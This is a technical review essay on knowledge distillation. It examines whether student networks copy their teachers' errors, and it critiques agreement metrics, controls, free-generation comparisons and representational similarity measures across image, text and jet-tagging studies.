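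Mason-Williams and colleagues also distilled Nano-GPT into students of ten widths, from 10% to 100% of the teacher's. At a teacher weight of 0.9, the widest student's gain in agreement with the teacher was about 2.4 times the narrowest's on right answers and more than 5 times on wrong answers. They conclude that extra capacity mainly amplifies the teacher's mistakes.

Wider networks are probably more accurate even without a teacher, so they would already give more of the teacher's right answers, leaving distillation fewer of those answers to add. It is also unclear which controls the gains are measured against. The paper counts 300 models for this experiment, which is exactly ten students for each combination of width and teacher weight and leaves none for controls.

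In another experiment, Nano-GPT students were trained to match the teacher's hidden activations instead of its output probabilities. The loss included the mean squared difference between the two networks' activations after the fourth or fifth of their six blocks. At a weight of 0.9, matching the fifth block lowered prediction disagreement to 0.204, while matching the fourth lowered it only to 0.241. In both cases, agreement rose more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right ones, and this asymmetry was stronger for the fifth block.

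The paper compares these students with an independent control whose disagreement was 0.252. But that control's results match those of the half-width Pico-GPT control on all six measures, so the table probably lists the wrong network. The Nano-GPT control elsewhere in the paper had a disagreement of 0.246. Compared with that control, matching the fourth block lowered disagreement by only 0.005, about half the reduction calculated from the table.

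### How much room the control leaves

Agreement usually has more room to rise on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right ones, so a larger gain in percentage points on the wrong answers doesn't show that students copy errors more readily. In the example with 100 inputs, a student could gain at most 6.7 points over the control on the right answers, but 70 on the wrong ones. If a distilled student agrees with the teacher on 87 of the 90 right answers and 5 of the 10 wrong ones, it gains 3.3 points on the right answers and 20 on the wrong ones. Yet distillation has removed three of the control's six disagreements on right answers and only two of its seven on wrong ones.

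*Beyond accuracy* (2020), which introduced error consistency, notes that most of the agreement between accurate classifiers comes from inputs that both get right. This agreement provides little evidence about whether they work in similar ways, and their few errors are more informative.

A fairer test of whether distillation favours errors is to compare the share of the control's disagreements that it removes on the teacher's right answers with the share it removes on the wrong ones. If distillation removed disagreements regardless of whether the teacher was right, the two shares would be equal. Calculating them requires the control's agreement rates on right and wrong answers, but Mason-Williams and colleagues report only the gains. The next table shows what the gains for the augmented ResNet-50s would mean at four possible rates. Each row is consistent with the teacher's accuracy of 63.9%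 and the control's overall disagreement of 0.196.

| Control's agreement on right answers | Control's agreement on wrong answers | Disagreements removed, right answers | Disagreements removed, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 67% | 22% | 36% |
| 90% | 63% | 26% | 33% |
| 92% | 60% | 33% | 30% |
| 94% | 56% | 43% | 27% |

Distillation removed equal shares of the disagreements on right and wrong answers if the control agrees with about 91.5% of the teacher's right answers. Below that rate, distillation removed a larger share of the disagreements on wrong answers, and above it, distillation removed a larger share of the disagreements on right answers.

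The published averages narrow the rate down, but not enough:

1. Adding the teacher's accuracy to the student's counts the images that both got right twice, and those that only one got right once.
2. The images that only one got right can't exceed the disagreement. The share that both got right is therefore at least (0.639 + 0.642 − 0.136) / 2, or about 0.572.
3. This is 89.6% of the images that the teacher got right. The control's agreement was 2.6 points lower than the student's, so it was at least 87.0%.
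4. The student's agreement can't exceed 100%, so the control's was at most 97.4%.

The break-even rate of 91.5% is inside this range, so the 12-point gain is compatible with a preference for errors, a preference for right answers, or no preference.

The same uncertainty applies to Nano-GPT. If its gains were exactly 2 and 10 points, the break-even rate would be about 91%, and the paper doesn't show whether the control was above or below that. The gains on wrong answers are still real, and a company worried about inherited faults has reason to care about them. But they don't establish that distillation transmits errors more strongly than right answers.

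### What the copied errors replaced

When a student gives the teacher's wrong answer, the control may have given the right answer or a different wrong one. Copying the teacher lowers accuracy in the first case and leaves it unchanged in the second.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) describes misclassification agreement, which is Cohen's kappa for two models' answers on only the inputs that both got wrong. It measures how often they give the same wrong answer, corrected for chance. It goes up in both of these cases, so it can't show which of them occurred.

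The published accuracies can show roughly how much each contributed, without the control's agreement rates. On inputs that the teacher got right, agreeing with it means being right. Any other change in the student's accuracy must come from inputs that the teacher got wrong:

change in accuracy = a × (gain on right answers) + (1 − a) × (change in the student's accuracy where the teacher was wrong)

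For the augmented ResNet-50s, the student's accuracy was 0.002 higher than the independent control's. Gains on the images the teacher got right raised it by 0.017, so losses on the images the teacher got wrong must have lowered it by 0.015. The teacher got 36.1% of all images wrong, so the student's accuracy on those was about 4 percentage points lower than the control's. Its agreement with the teacher on them was 12 points higher. About 4 of those points could come from images the control got right, so the other 8 must have come from images where the control gave a different wrong answer from the teacher's.

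The table gives the net changes on inputs the teacher got wrong, in percentage points, for these students and for Pico-GPT at a temperature of 1.

| Student's answer | Augmented ResNet-50 | Pico-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's wrong answer | +12 | +6.3 |
| The right answer | −4 | −1.8 |
| Another wrong answer | −8 | −4.5 |

In both settings, about two-thirds or more of the extra shared errors replaced other errors. This helps explain why the augmented students agreed so much more with their teacher while their accuracy hardly changed. They gained slightly more accuracy by copying its right answers than they lost by copying its mistakes.

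Replacing one error with another can matter to users even when accuracy stays the same. For example, a student that used to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck might now mistake it for a carrot, as its teacher does, which is a worse mistake.

### Shared mistakes in jet tagging

Agarwal and colleagues report the kind of baseline rates that are missing for the image and text models. They set each network's threshold to keep half the top-quark jets, then counted the background jets (particle sprays that don't come from top quarks) that it wrongly accepted. There are only two possible answers, so when two networks disagree, exactly one is right, and a student can't replace its teacher's error with a different one.

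The next table shows the results for the Transformer student, a small network with about 188,000 parameters. There were about 202,000 background jets in total. The number each teacher accepted is an estimate based on its average rejection rate. ParT is the weakest of the six teachers, and ParT-f.t. is the strongest.

| Teacher and its answer | Disagreements without distillation | With distillation | Share removed | Gain in agreement |
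|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParT, right (about 201,500 jets) | 185 | 87 | 53% | 0.05 points |
| ParT, wrong (about 513) | 184 | 141 | 23% | 8.4 points |
| ParT-f.t., right (about 201,700) | 303 | 100 | 67% | 0.10 points |
| ParT-f.t., wrong (about 314) | 103 | 79 | 23% | 7.6 points |

Distillation raised agreement with both teachers by far more percentage points on jets the teachers had misclassified than on jets they had classified correctly. But it removed a much larger share of the disagreements on the correctly classified jets. With ParT-f.t. as the teacher, the student made 203 fewer mistakes on jets the teacher had classified correctly and 24 more on jets it had misclassified.

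The comparison with ParT is cleaner because the student trained without a teacher was about as good as ParT, so their disagreements were split almost evenly, at 185 and 184. But distillation removed 98 from the first group and only 43 from the second.

In all 30 combinations of teacher and student, the distilled student shared more of its teacher's mistakes than the same network trained alone did, but it also lost more mistakes than it gained. The closest case was a student of ParT that lost 102 mistakes and gained 67. By the same estimates, distillation removed between 41% and 69% of the disagreements where the teacher was right, and between about 6% and 33% of those where the teacher was wrong.

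Some of the student's improvement on jets the teacher classified correctly may not come from copying. Anything that makes a student more accurate will reduce its mistakes on those jets, and Agarwal and colleagues had no uniform-target control to measure how much the softer targets contributed.

There is better evidence that the shared mistakes came from the teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept the jet if its own teacher had. Like Stanton and colleagues' control, this comparison cancels out mistakes that any distilled network would make.

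Agarwal and colleagues also divided the jets of each class into ten equal groups by how much probability the teacher gave the true class. The strongest teacher mistook about half of the top-quark jets in the lowest group for background. Students trained without a teacher did better than the teacher on this group, while distilled students repeated more of the teacher's mistakes. In almost every other group where student and teacher differed, following the teacher helped.

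### What the gradient explains

Mason-Williams and colleagues explain the copying of errors by the gradient of the distillation loss, which determines how training changes each of the student's logits. With s for the student's probabilities, t for the teacher's and y for the label, at a temperature of 1:

1. The cross-entropy between a target q and the student's probabilities is −Σⱼ qⱼ ln sⱼ. Substituting the softmax for sⱼ gives ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − Σⱼ qⱼ zⱼ, because the target's probabilities add up to 1.
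2. The derivative with respect to the logit zₖ is sₖ − qₖ.
3. The label term therefore contributes sₖ − yₖ. The KL term contributes sₖ − tₖ, since it differs from a cross-entropy only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student.
4. The weighted sum is (1 − α)(sₖ − yₖ) + α(sₖ − tₖ), which simplifies to sₖ − (1 − α)yₖ − αtₖ.
5. For a wrong class, yₖ is 0, which leaves sₖ − αtₖ.

Training moves each logit against the gradient of the loss, so it raises a wrong class's logit whenever the student gives that class less than α times the teacher's probability. This effect is stronger when the teacher weight α is higher or the teacher gives the class more probability. Uniform targets replace tₖ with 1/K for every class, so they don't favour any particular wrong answer.

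This also fits the difference between the two ResNet-50 teachers, since only the augmented one gave wrong classes much probability on its training images.

But the formula doesn't give the teacher's errors any special weight. For the right class, the gradient is sₖ − (1 − α) − αtₖ, so the teacher's probability has the same weight, α, as it does for a wrong class. The label also favours the right class, so a control can learn the teacher's right answers from the labels alone. That is enough to make the gain in agreement larger on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right ones, even if the student treats all of the teacher's probabilities alike.

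The gradient also shows when a student should copy an error on a training example. If the student fits the combined target exactly, the teacher's wrong class w beats the right class r only if

αt_w > (1 − α) + αt_r

which means that the teacher's probability for w must exceed its probability for r by more than (1 − α)/α. At α = 0.9, a gap of more than 0.11 is enough. At α = 0.5, the gap would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. If a teacher gives 60% to garbage truck and 30% to BMW for a photograph of a BMW, the combined target at α = 0.9 is 54% garbage truck and 37% BMW. At α = 0.5, it is 30% garbage truck and 65% BMW.

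Yet the augmented ResNet-50 students' disagreement had already fallen to 0.154 at α = 0.5, which gave them 70% of the reduction they reached at 0.9. Copying the teacher's top answers on mislabelled training images probably can't explain much of that. More likely, the student learns to give wrong classes similar probabilities to the teacher's, which then leads it to make similar mistakes on new images. The gradient can't show whether this carries over to new images, because it applies only to the training examples. It also doesn't cover the students trained to match hidden activations, as Mason-Williams and colleagues acknowledge.

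### Planting an error in the teacher

Mason-Williams and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that students copy specific errors. They trained a Nano-GPT teacher on Shakespeare text in which they had replaced every "the" with "tha". They distilled it into students that also learned from the ordinary text, and counted how often each network completed "th" as "tha" or "the".

| | "tha" | "the" |
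|---|---|---|
| Altered teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Labels alone | 106 | 665 |
| Distilled, α = 0.1 | 106 | 676 |
| Distilled, α = 0.5 | 199 | 583 |
| Distilled, α = 0.9 | 436 | 344 |
| Uniform targets, α = 0.9 | 127 | 826 |

At α = 0.9, the student wrote "tha" almost as often as the teacher. The same was true of the other two altered teachers, which wrote it 534 and 513 times, compared with 518 and 519 for their students. The hundred or so cases in the controls are probably the beginnings of ordinary words such as "that". The teacher's 285 uses of "the" are harder to explain if its training text contained none, but the replacement may have been incomplete.

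The effect of the teacher weight roughly follows the condition above. At a weight of 0.1, the student copied nothing. It moved about a quarter of the way from the control to the teacher at 0.5, and 95% of the way at 0.9. Partial copying at 0.5 is possible because "th" can precede either letter in ordinary text, so the labels don't always favour "the".

On ordinary test text, the altered teacher predicted 56.2% of characters correctly, compared with 57.3% for the unaltered one, so accuracy alone would have been weak evidence of the alteration.

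The planted error was unusually easy to learn because it was consistent and affected one of the most common words in English. The experiment shows that distillation can pass on a particular fault almost completely, but not how often it passes on an ordinary teacher's rarer and less regular faults.

The direction of the KL divergence may also matter. *ErrOPD* (2026) planted errors in language models and distilled those models into students, which trained on the students' own responses. In one test, the teacher learned to write lists of item IDs from examples, a fifth of which had a made-up string as the seventh ID. Students trained with KL from teacher to student, the direction in the usual distillation loss, put a non-existent ID in seventh place in 12.3% of 2,400 samples, while students trained with KL from student to teacher never did.

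A likely reason is that KL from teacher to student heavily penalises a student for giving very low probability to a token the teacher often produces. With KL from student to teacher, a token the student almost never produces adds little to the loss, even if the teacher often produces it.

Even the students that picked up the fault didn't reproduce it exactly. Only 3.6% of the samples had a seventh ID that began with the same three characters as the planted string, and the rest of the false IDs were other made-up strings. A test that searched only for the teacher's exact error would have missed most of them.

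## What comparing outputs on a test set leaves out

All four measures compare two models on a particular set of inputs, so the results hold only for similar inputs. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models may agree closely on a test set only because it is easy, and that models tend to differ more on inputs unlike the training data.

Rare inputs also have little effect on an average. Suppose one photograph in a thousand was taken at night, and the student disagrees with its teacher on all of these. This adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall disagreement, and a test set of 10,000 images would contain only about ten such photographs. Even if two models agree on all of 300 randomly chosen inputs, their true disagreement rate could still be almost 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

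### Looking for hidden differences

Testers can look for such differences with metamorphic testing, which changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the answer. Renaming a variable in a program, for example, shouldn't change what a model concludes about the program. Wang cites a study that applied this idea to distilled models of computer code and found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy did not reveal. Under adversarial attacks, which alter inputs deliberately to cause errors, the students' performance dropped by up to 285% more than their teachers'. Both figures are worst cases.

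*Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) describes an automatic search for images on which a compressed model and its original disagree. The search repeatedly alters images, guided by how far apart the two models' outputs are and whether an image produces probabilities not seen before. It needs only the models' outputs and works on distilled, pruned and quantised models. Such a search can show that disagreements exist, but not how often users would encounter them.

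Language models have similar hidden differences. *Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models* (2024) compares BERT-large, a language model from 2018, with five compressed versions. All five differed significantly from the original in their errors, internal representations and vulnerability to adversarial attacks.

In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) address students that match their teachers' perplexity but are less truthful or make worse moral judgements. They adjusted distilled GPT-2 models to favour good answers over bad ones. The models' scores improved by 5.3% to 8.6% on moral judgements and by 1.6% to 4.8% on truthfulness, while perplexity worsened by at most 1.6%. The experiments did not measure how much damage distillation had done. But if trustworthiness can improve with so little change in perplexity,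 it can probably also decline with little change in perplexity.

A single test score also does not measure uncertainty. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* found that training on one sampled answer per question makes a student's answers vary too little, but that separately distilled students differ substantially.

The same paper tested how noise in the teacher's outputs affects students that predict house prices, with 1,000 students at each noise level. The variance between students grew roughly in proportion to the variance of the noise for linear regression, and faster than that for neural networks. Averaging k teacher answers per question divides the noise variance by k but requires running the teacher k times.

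### Reporting the losses

Wang proposes that anyone who publishes a distilled model should measure what it lost. For a capability c, the loss is

loss = average over inputs x from D of d(φ(teacher, x), φ(student, x))

Here φ is an observable sign of the capability, d measures how much the two models differ in φ, and D is a set of inputs on which the capability matters. Prediction disagreement fits this formula if φ is the top answer, d is 1 when the answers differ and 0 otherwise, and D is the ordinary test set. For a system that answers questions from documents, φ could be the passages it cites, and D could include questions that the documents don't answer.

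A "Distillation Loss Statement" would list the intended use, the main score, the other capabilities that matter for that use and how well the student should preserve them. It would also give the test conditions, the losses found, the reasons for accepting them and what they mean for deployment. Wang acknowledges that many capabilities are hard to measure and that some teacher behaviour isn't worth keeping, and doesn't ask for lossless distillation.

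The proposal would make a loss harder to overlook, but the publisher still chooses which capabilities to test. The formula also includes no control, so a loss measured this way may not result from distillation.

### Fixed text and free generation

Language models can also be compared on fixed prefixes, where both models read the same text and predict the next token at each position, or in free generation, where each model continues from the text it has already written.

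Suppose a teacher writes "The train leaves at nine" and a student writes "Yes, the train leaves at nine". Comparing the words position by position would find no matches, although the student only added a word at the start. A fixed-prefix comparison would record one difference at the first word and then have the student continue from the teacher's text.

Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, use a fixed prefix for this reason. They had Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, answer 15 prompts, always choosing its most likely token. They then ran a lightly compressed copy on these answers, predicting each token from the tokens before it. The copy's top choice matched the original's at 98.1% of the 6,531 positions.

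Even so, the copy would have written a different text for every prompt. Each of the 15 answers contained at least one changed token, and the copy would have made the first change in free generation too, because the text before it would have been the same. Helcig and colleagues describe all the changes as minor and stylistic. They also found changes spread evenly through the answers, and conclude that errors don't build up over longer texts. But the copy predicted each token from a fixed prefix that contained none of its earlier errors, so this comparison can't show whether errors would build up in the copy's own writing.

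*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) proves that a small error per token on the teacher's text can, in the worst case, lead to a total error that grows with the square of the length when the student generates its own text. For example, a student that has a 0.1% chance of a wrong token at each step, and gets every later token wrong after its first mistake, would average about 4.9 wrong tokens in a text of 100 and 18.8 in a text of 200. If mistakes didn't affect later tokens, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2. Real students can recover from many mistakes, so they should normally fall in between.

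*DistillLens* (2026) measures this extra error as

excess error = R(l) − l · ε(l)

where R(l) is the student's total divergence from the teacher over l tokens of the student's own text, and ε(l) is its average divergence per token on the teacher's text. The excess is zero if the student matches the teacher equally well on both.

The two kinds of comparison can rank students differently. In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, Wang, Kacuila and colleagues (2026) distilled a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters into students with three billion. Some students learned only to match the teacher's probabilities, while others also learned from single tokens sampled from the teacher. The second group matched the teacher less well on the teacher's text but better on text they generated themselves, and they scored higher on benchmarks. A fixed-prefix comparison alone would therefore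 have favored the students that were worse copies of the teacher in free generation.

Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing "bridges", where the next token has to be exact, from "gardens", where several would do. Replacing a plus sign with a minus sign can ruin a derivation, while replacing "excellent" with "great" rarely matters. Training on sampled tokens makes the student concentrate its probability on the teacher's likely choices, which helps at bridges. Matching the teacher's full probabilities preserves variety in gardens. The theory gives an upper bound on the extra error, but doesn't prove that the difference between bridges and gardens explains the improvement.

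For freely generated text, *Divergent Token Metrics* (2023) proposes recording the position of the first token that differs between two models' outputs. This measure needs a baseline, because even identical models can produce different texts. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran models with different inference software and recorded where the outputs first differed from a reference version. The outputs differed much earlier on hard benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Comparisons of a student with its teacher that use this measure should therefore run both on the same software.

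### When the teacher disagrees with itself

Many language models sample their answers, so asking the same question twice can give two different answers. If a teacher chooses A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, two of its own answers match with probability

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

Suppose a teacher samples its answer to a question, giving A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. A perfect copy that samples in the same way would agree with a fresh answer from the teacher only 58% of the time. A student that always answers A would agree 70% of the time, even though it has lost all of the teacher's uncertainty.

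The table shows agreement for four students of this teacher. In the last column, teacher and student use the same random number between 0 and 1 for each answer, and each chooses A if the number is below its own probability of A.

| Student's probability of A | Agreement, separate draws | Agreement, shared random number |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 70% (perfect copy) | 58% | 100% |
| 90% | 66% | 80% |
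| 100% | 70% | 70% |

When the teacher and student sample their answers separately, they agree more often as the student becomes more certain of A, the teacher's most likely answer. When they sample using the same random number, agreement is highest if the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. Helcig and colleagues use agreement under a shared random number, which equals one minus total variation, as their main measure of how faithful a compressed model is. Computing it requires the models' probabilities, while agreement between separate samples can be measured from their answers alone.

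If only the teacher's answers are available, one can ask it the same question repeatedly and measure how often it agrees with itself. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (Niu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did this for a simulated stock market in which 200 language-model agents analyse the news and then buy or sell. The paper distilled the agents into a small network that always makes the same decision in the same situation, and reran the teacher about 20 times for each of 1,998 test situations.

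They measured agreement with the originally recorded decisions as balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: the share of the teacher's purchases that a model reproduced and the share of the teacher's sales that it reproduced. In one condition, the teacher and student both read the teacher's original analysis. In the other, each first wrote a new analysis.

| | Teacher run again | Student | Student / teacher | Always the same decision / teacher |
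|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original analysis | 0.937 | 0.910 | 97.1% | 53.4% |
| New analysis | 0.786 | 0.725 | 92.3% | 63.6% |

The student's balanced accuracy of 0.725 is much closer to the teacher's 0.786 than to a perfect score. But dividing the student's score by the teacher's makes weak students look better than they are, since a student that always bought would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and still reach 63.6% of the teacher's score. Subtracting 0.5 from both scores before dividing puts the student at 94% of the teacher's level with the original analysis and only 79% with a new one.

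A student that doesn't sample can exceed the teacher's level. In the example with A and B, the student that always answers A would have a ratio of 0.70 / 0.58, or 1.21. Niu and colleagues therefore also compared the student's most likely decision with the one the teacher made most often. These matched in 93.1% of situations with the original analysis and 77.0% with a new one. Some mismatches may be near-ties that 20 runs can't settle.

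The student also did worse when it relied on its own earlier outputs. Over the full test period, its balanced accuracy was 0.835 when it read the teacher's records and 0.778 when it read its own. Without training on a mixture of the two, the student would have scored 0.719 when reading its own records. These results come from one simulator and one recorded run. The re-sampling alone took almost 120,000 calls to the teacher.

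### The same answers from different cues

Ramesh and colleagues' students sometimes reached the right answer by different written steps from their teacher's. A student can also rely on different input features than its teacher does. Wu, Lubana and colleagues tested this in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* using images that contained up to three cues to the correct class: a CIFAR-10 photograph, a picture of a piece of clothing, and a box of random pixels whose position depended on the class. They trained ResNet-18 teachers and students on different combinations of cues, then removed cues to see which ones each network used.

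When both networks had access to the box, they relied on it and ignored the photograph and the clothing. This is an example of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn the easiest cue that works. A student could also learn a cue that was absent from its teacher's training images. Suppose the teacher relied on the box and the student was trained on images with both the box and the clothing. The teacher labelled these images correctly, so the student could learn to predict the labels from the clothing. The two networks might then agree on every image with both cues but disagree on images with only one.

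Wu and colleagues also tried training students to match how the teacher's outputs respond to small changes in the input, or to match the features in its second-to-last layer. Both methods often brought students closer to their teachers, but neither transferred the teacher's use of cues perfectly.

### Inside GPT-2 and DistilGPT2

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the internal workings of GPT-2, a 12-layer language model, with those of its six-layer student, DistilGPT2. The task was to continue a series of numbers scattered through text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." They measured performance as the logit of the correct next number minus the logit of the last number already given.

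To find each model's circuit, the set of parts it uses for the task, they proceeded as follows:

1. They replaced the output of one part with its average over scrambled prompts, which removes the information that the part normally supplies.
2. If this lowered performance by at least 20%, they kept the part as a member of the circuit.
3. They tested the connections between the remaining parts in a similar way.
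4. They examined what each part responded to and matched parts with similar roles across the two models.

The circuits accounted for most of the performance. Both models kept about 80% of their performance with everything outside the circuit disabled, and neither could do the task with only the circuit disabled.

Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and both circuits contained heads with similar roles. But disabling a head reduced the student's performance more than the teacher's. The table shows the reduction for each head as a percentage of the model's own performance, with the implied drop in logits in brackets.

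| Role of the attention head | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting numbers | 33% (2.0) | 88% (3.3) |
| Moving numbers to the end of the text | 42% (2.5) | 73% (2.7) |
| Finding the next number | 35% (2.1) | 78% (2.9) |
| Detecting repeated items | 28% (1.7) | no matching head |

The student had also merged some parts. One of its feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, resembled two of GPT-2's. Another GPT-2 block, which pushed slightly towards the wrong answer, had no counterpart in the student.

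Haskins and Adams conclude that students rely more heavily on fewer parts and may therefore be less robust. They found the same pattern in BERT and its student DistilBERT, and in a Llama model with eight billion parameters and its student with four billion. The percentages exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the student performed worse to begin with (3.75 compared with 6.11). For the heads that move numbers, the teacher's and student's logits drop by nearly the same amount.

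The performance gap means that the two models' outputs also differed, so this comparison isn't a clean case of different computations producing equal outputs. On two other tasks, DistilGPT2 on average preferred the wrong answer while GPT-2 preferred the right one. A network with half the layers would probably rely more on each part however it was trained, and the study had no equally small model trained without a teacher. The study shows that students can differ internally from their teachers, but not how much of the difference distillation caused.

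### What counts as the same hidden layer

Each output probability refers to the same class in both models, so the outputs can be compared directly. Neurons in hidden layers don't necessarily correspond in this way, so researchers first have to decide which differences to ignore. Most measures of hidden-layer similarity ignore the order of the neurons. Many also ignore rotations, which preserve the distances between the representations of different inputs, and some ignore any reversible linear change.

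How similar two hidden layers appear depends on which changes the similarity measure ignores. Suppose someone multiplies one neuron's output by ten and divides its outgoing weights by ten. The next layer receives the same signal as before, so the network's outputs don't change. A measure that ignores all reversible linear changes gives the original and rescaled layers a perfect score, but one that ignores only rotations doesn't.

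Klabunde and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether measures of similarity between layers should ignore all reversible linear changes. Some researchers think they should, because the next layer could undo those changes. Others object that when a layer has more neurons than there are test inputs, almost any two layers can score as identical on such a measure. They also point out that these changes affect how a network trains.

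Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that represent each input and each class as a vector and compute each logit as the dot product of the two. They show that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities on all inputs, and their vectors are varied enough, their representations differ only by a reversible linear change. But if the probabilities are only close, the representations can be entirely different, even when representations that differ by a reversible linear change are counted as the same.

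Two models can arrange their classes around a circle in different orders, with BMW next to garbage truck in one and next to carrot in the other. If the class vectors get longer while their directions stay the same, then for an input that both models classify as BMW, the probability of BMW rises towards one and the probabilities of its neighbours shrink towards zero. The KL divergence between the models also approaches zero, although the arrangements remain different. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10, some of which performed about equally well but had quite different representations.

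A low KL divergence from a confident teacher is weak evidence that the student's hidden layers resemble the teacher's. Nielsen and colleagues propose a distance based on how log probabilities vary across inputs and classes, which is sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. They prove that when this distance is small, the two models' representations are similar up to an invertible linear transformation.
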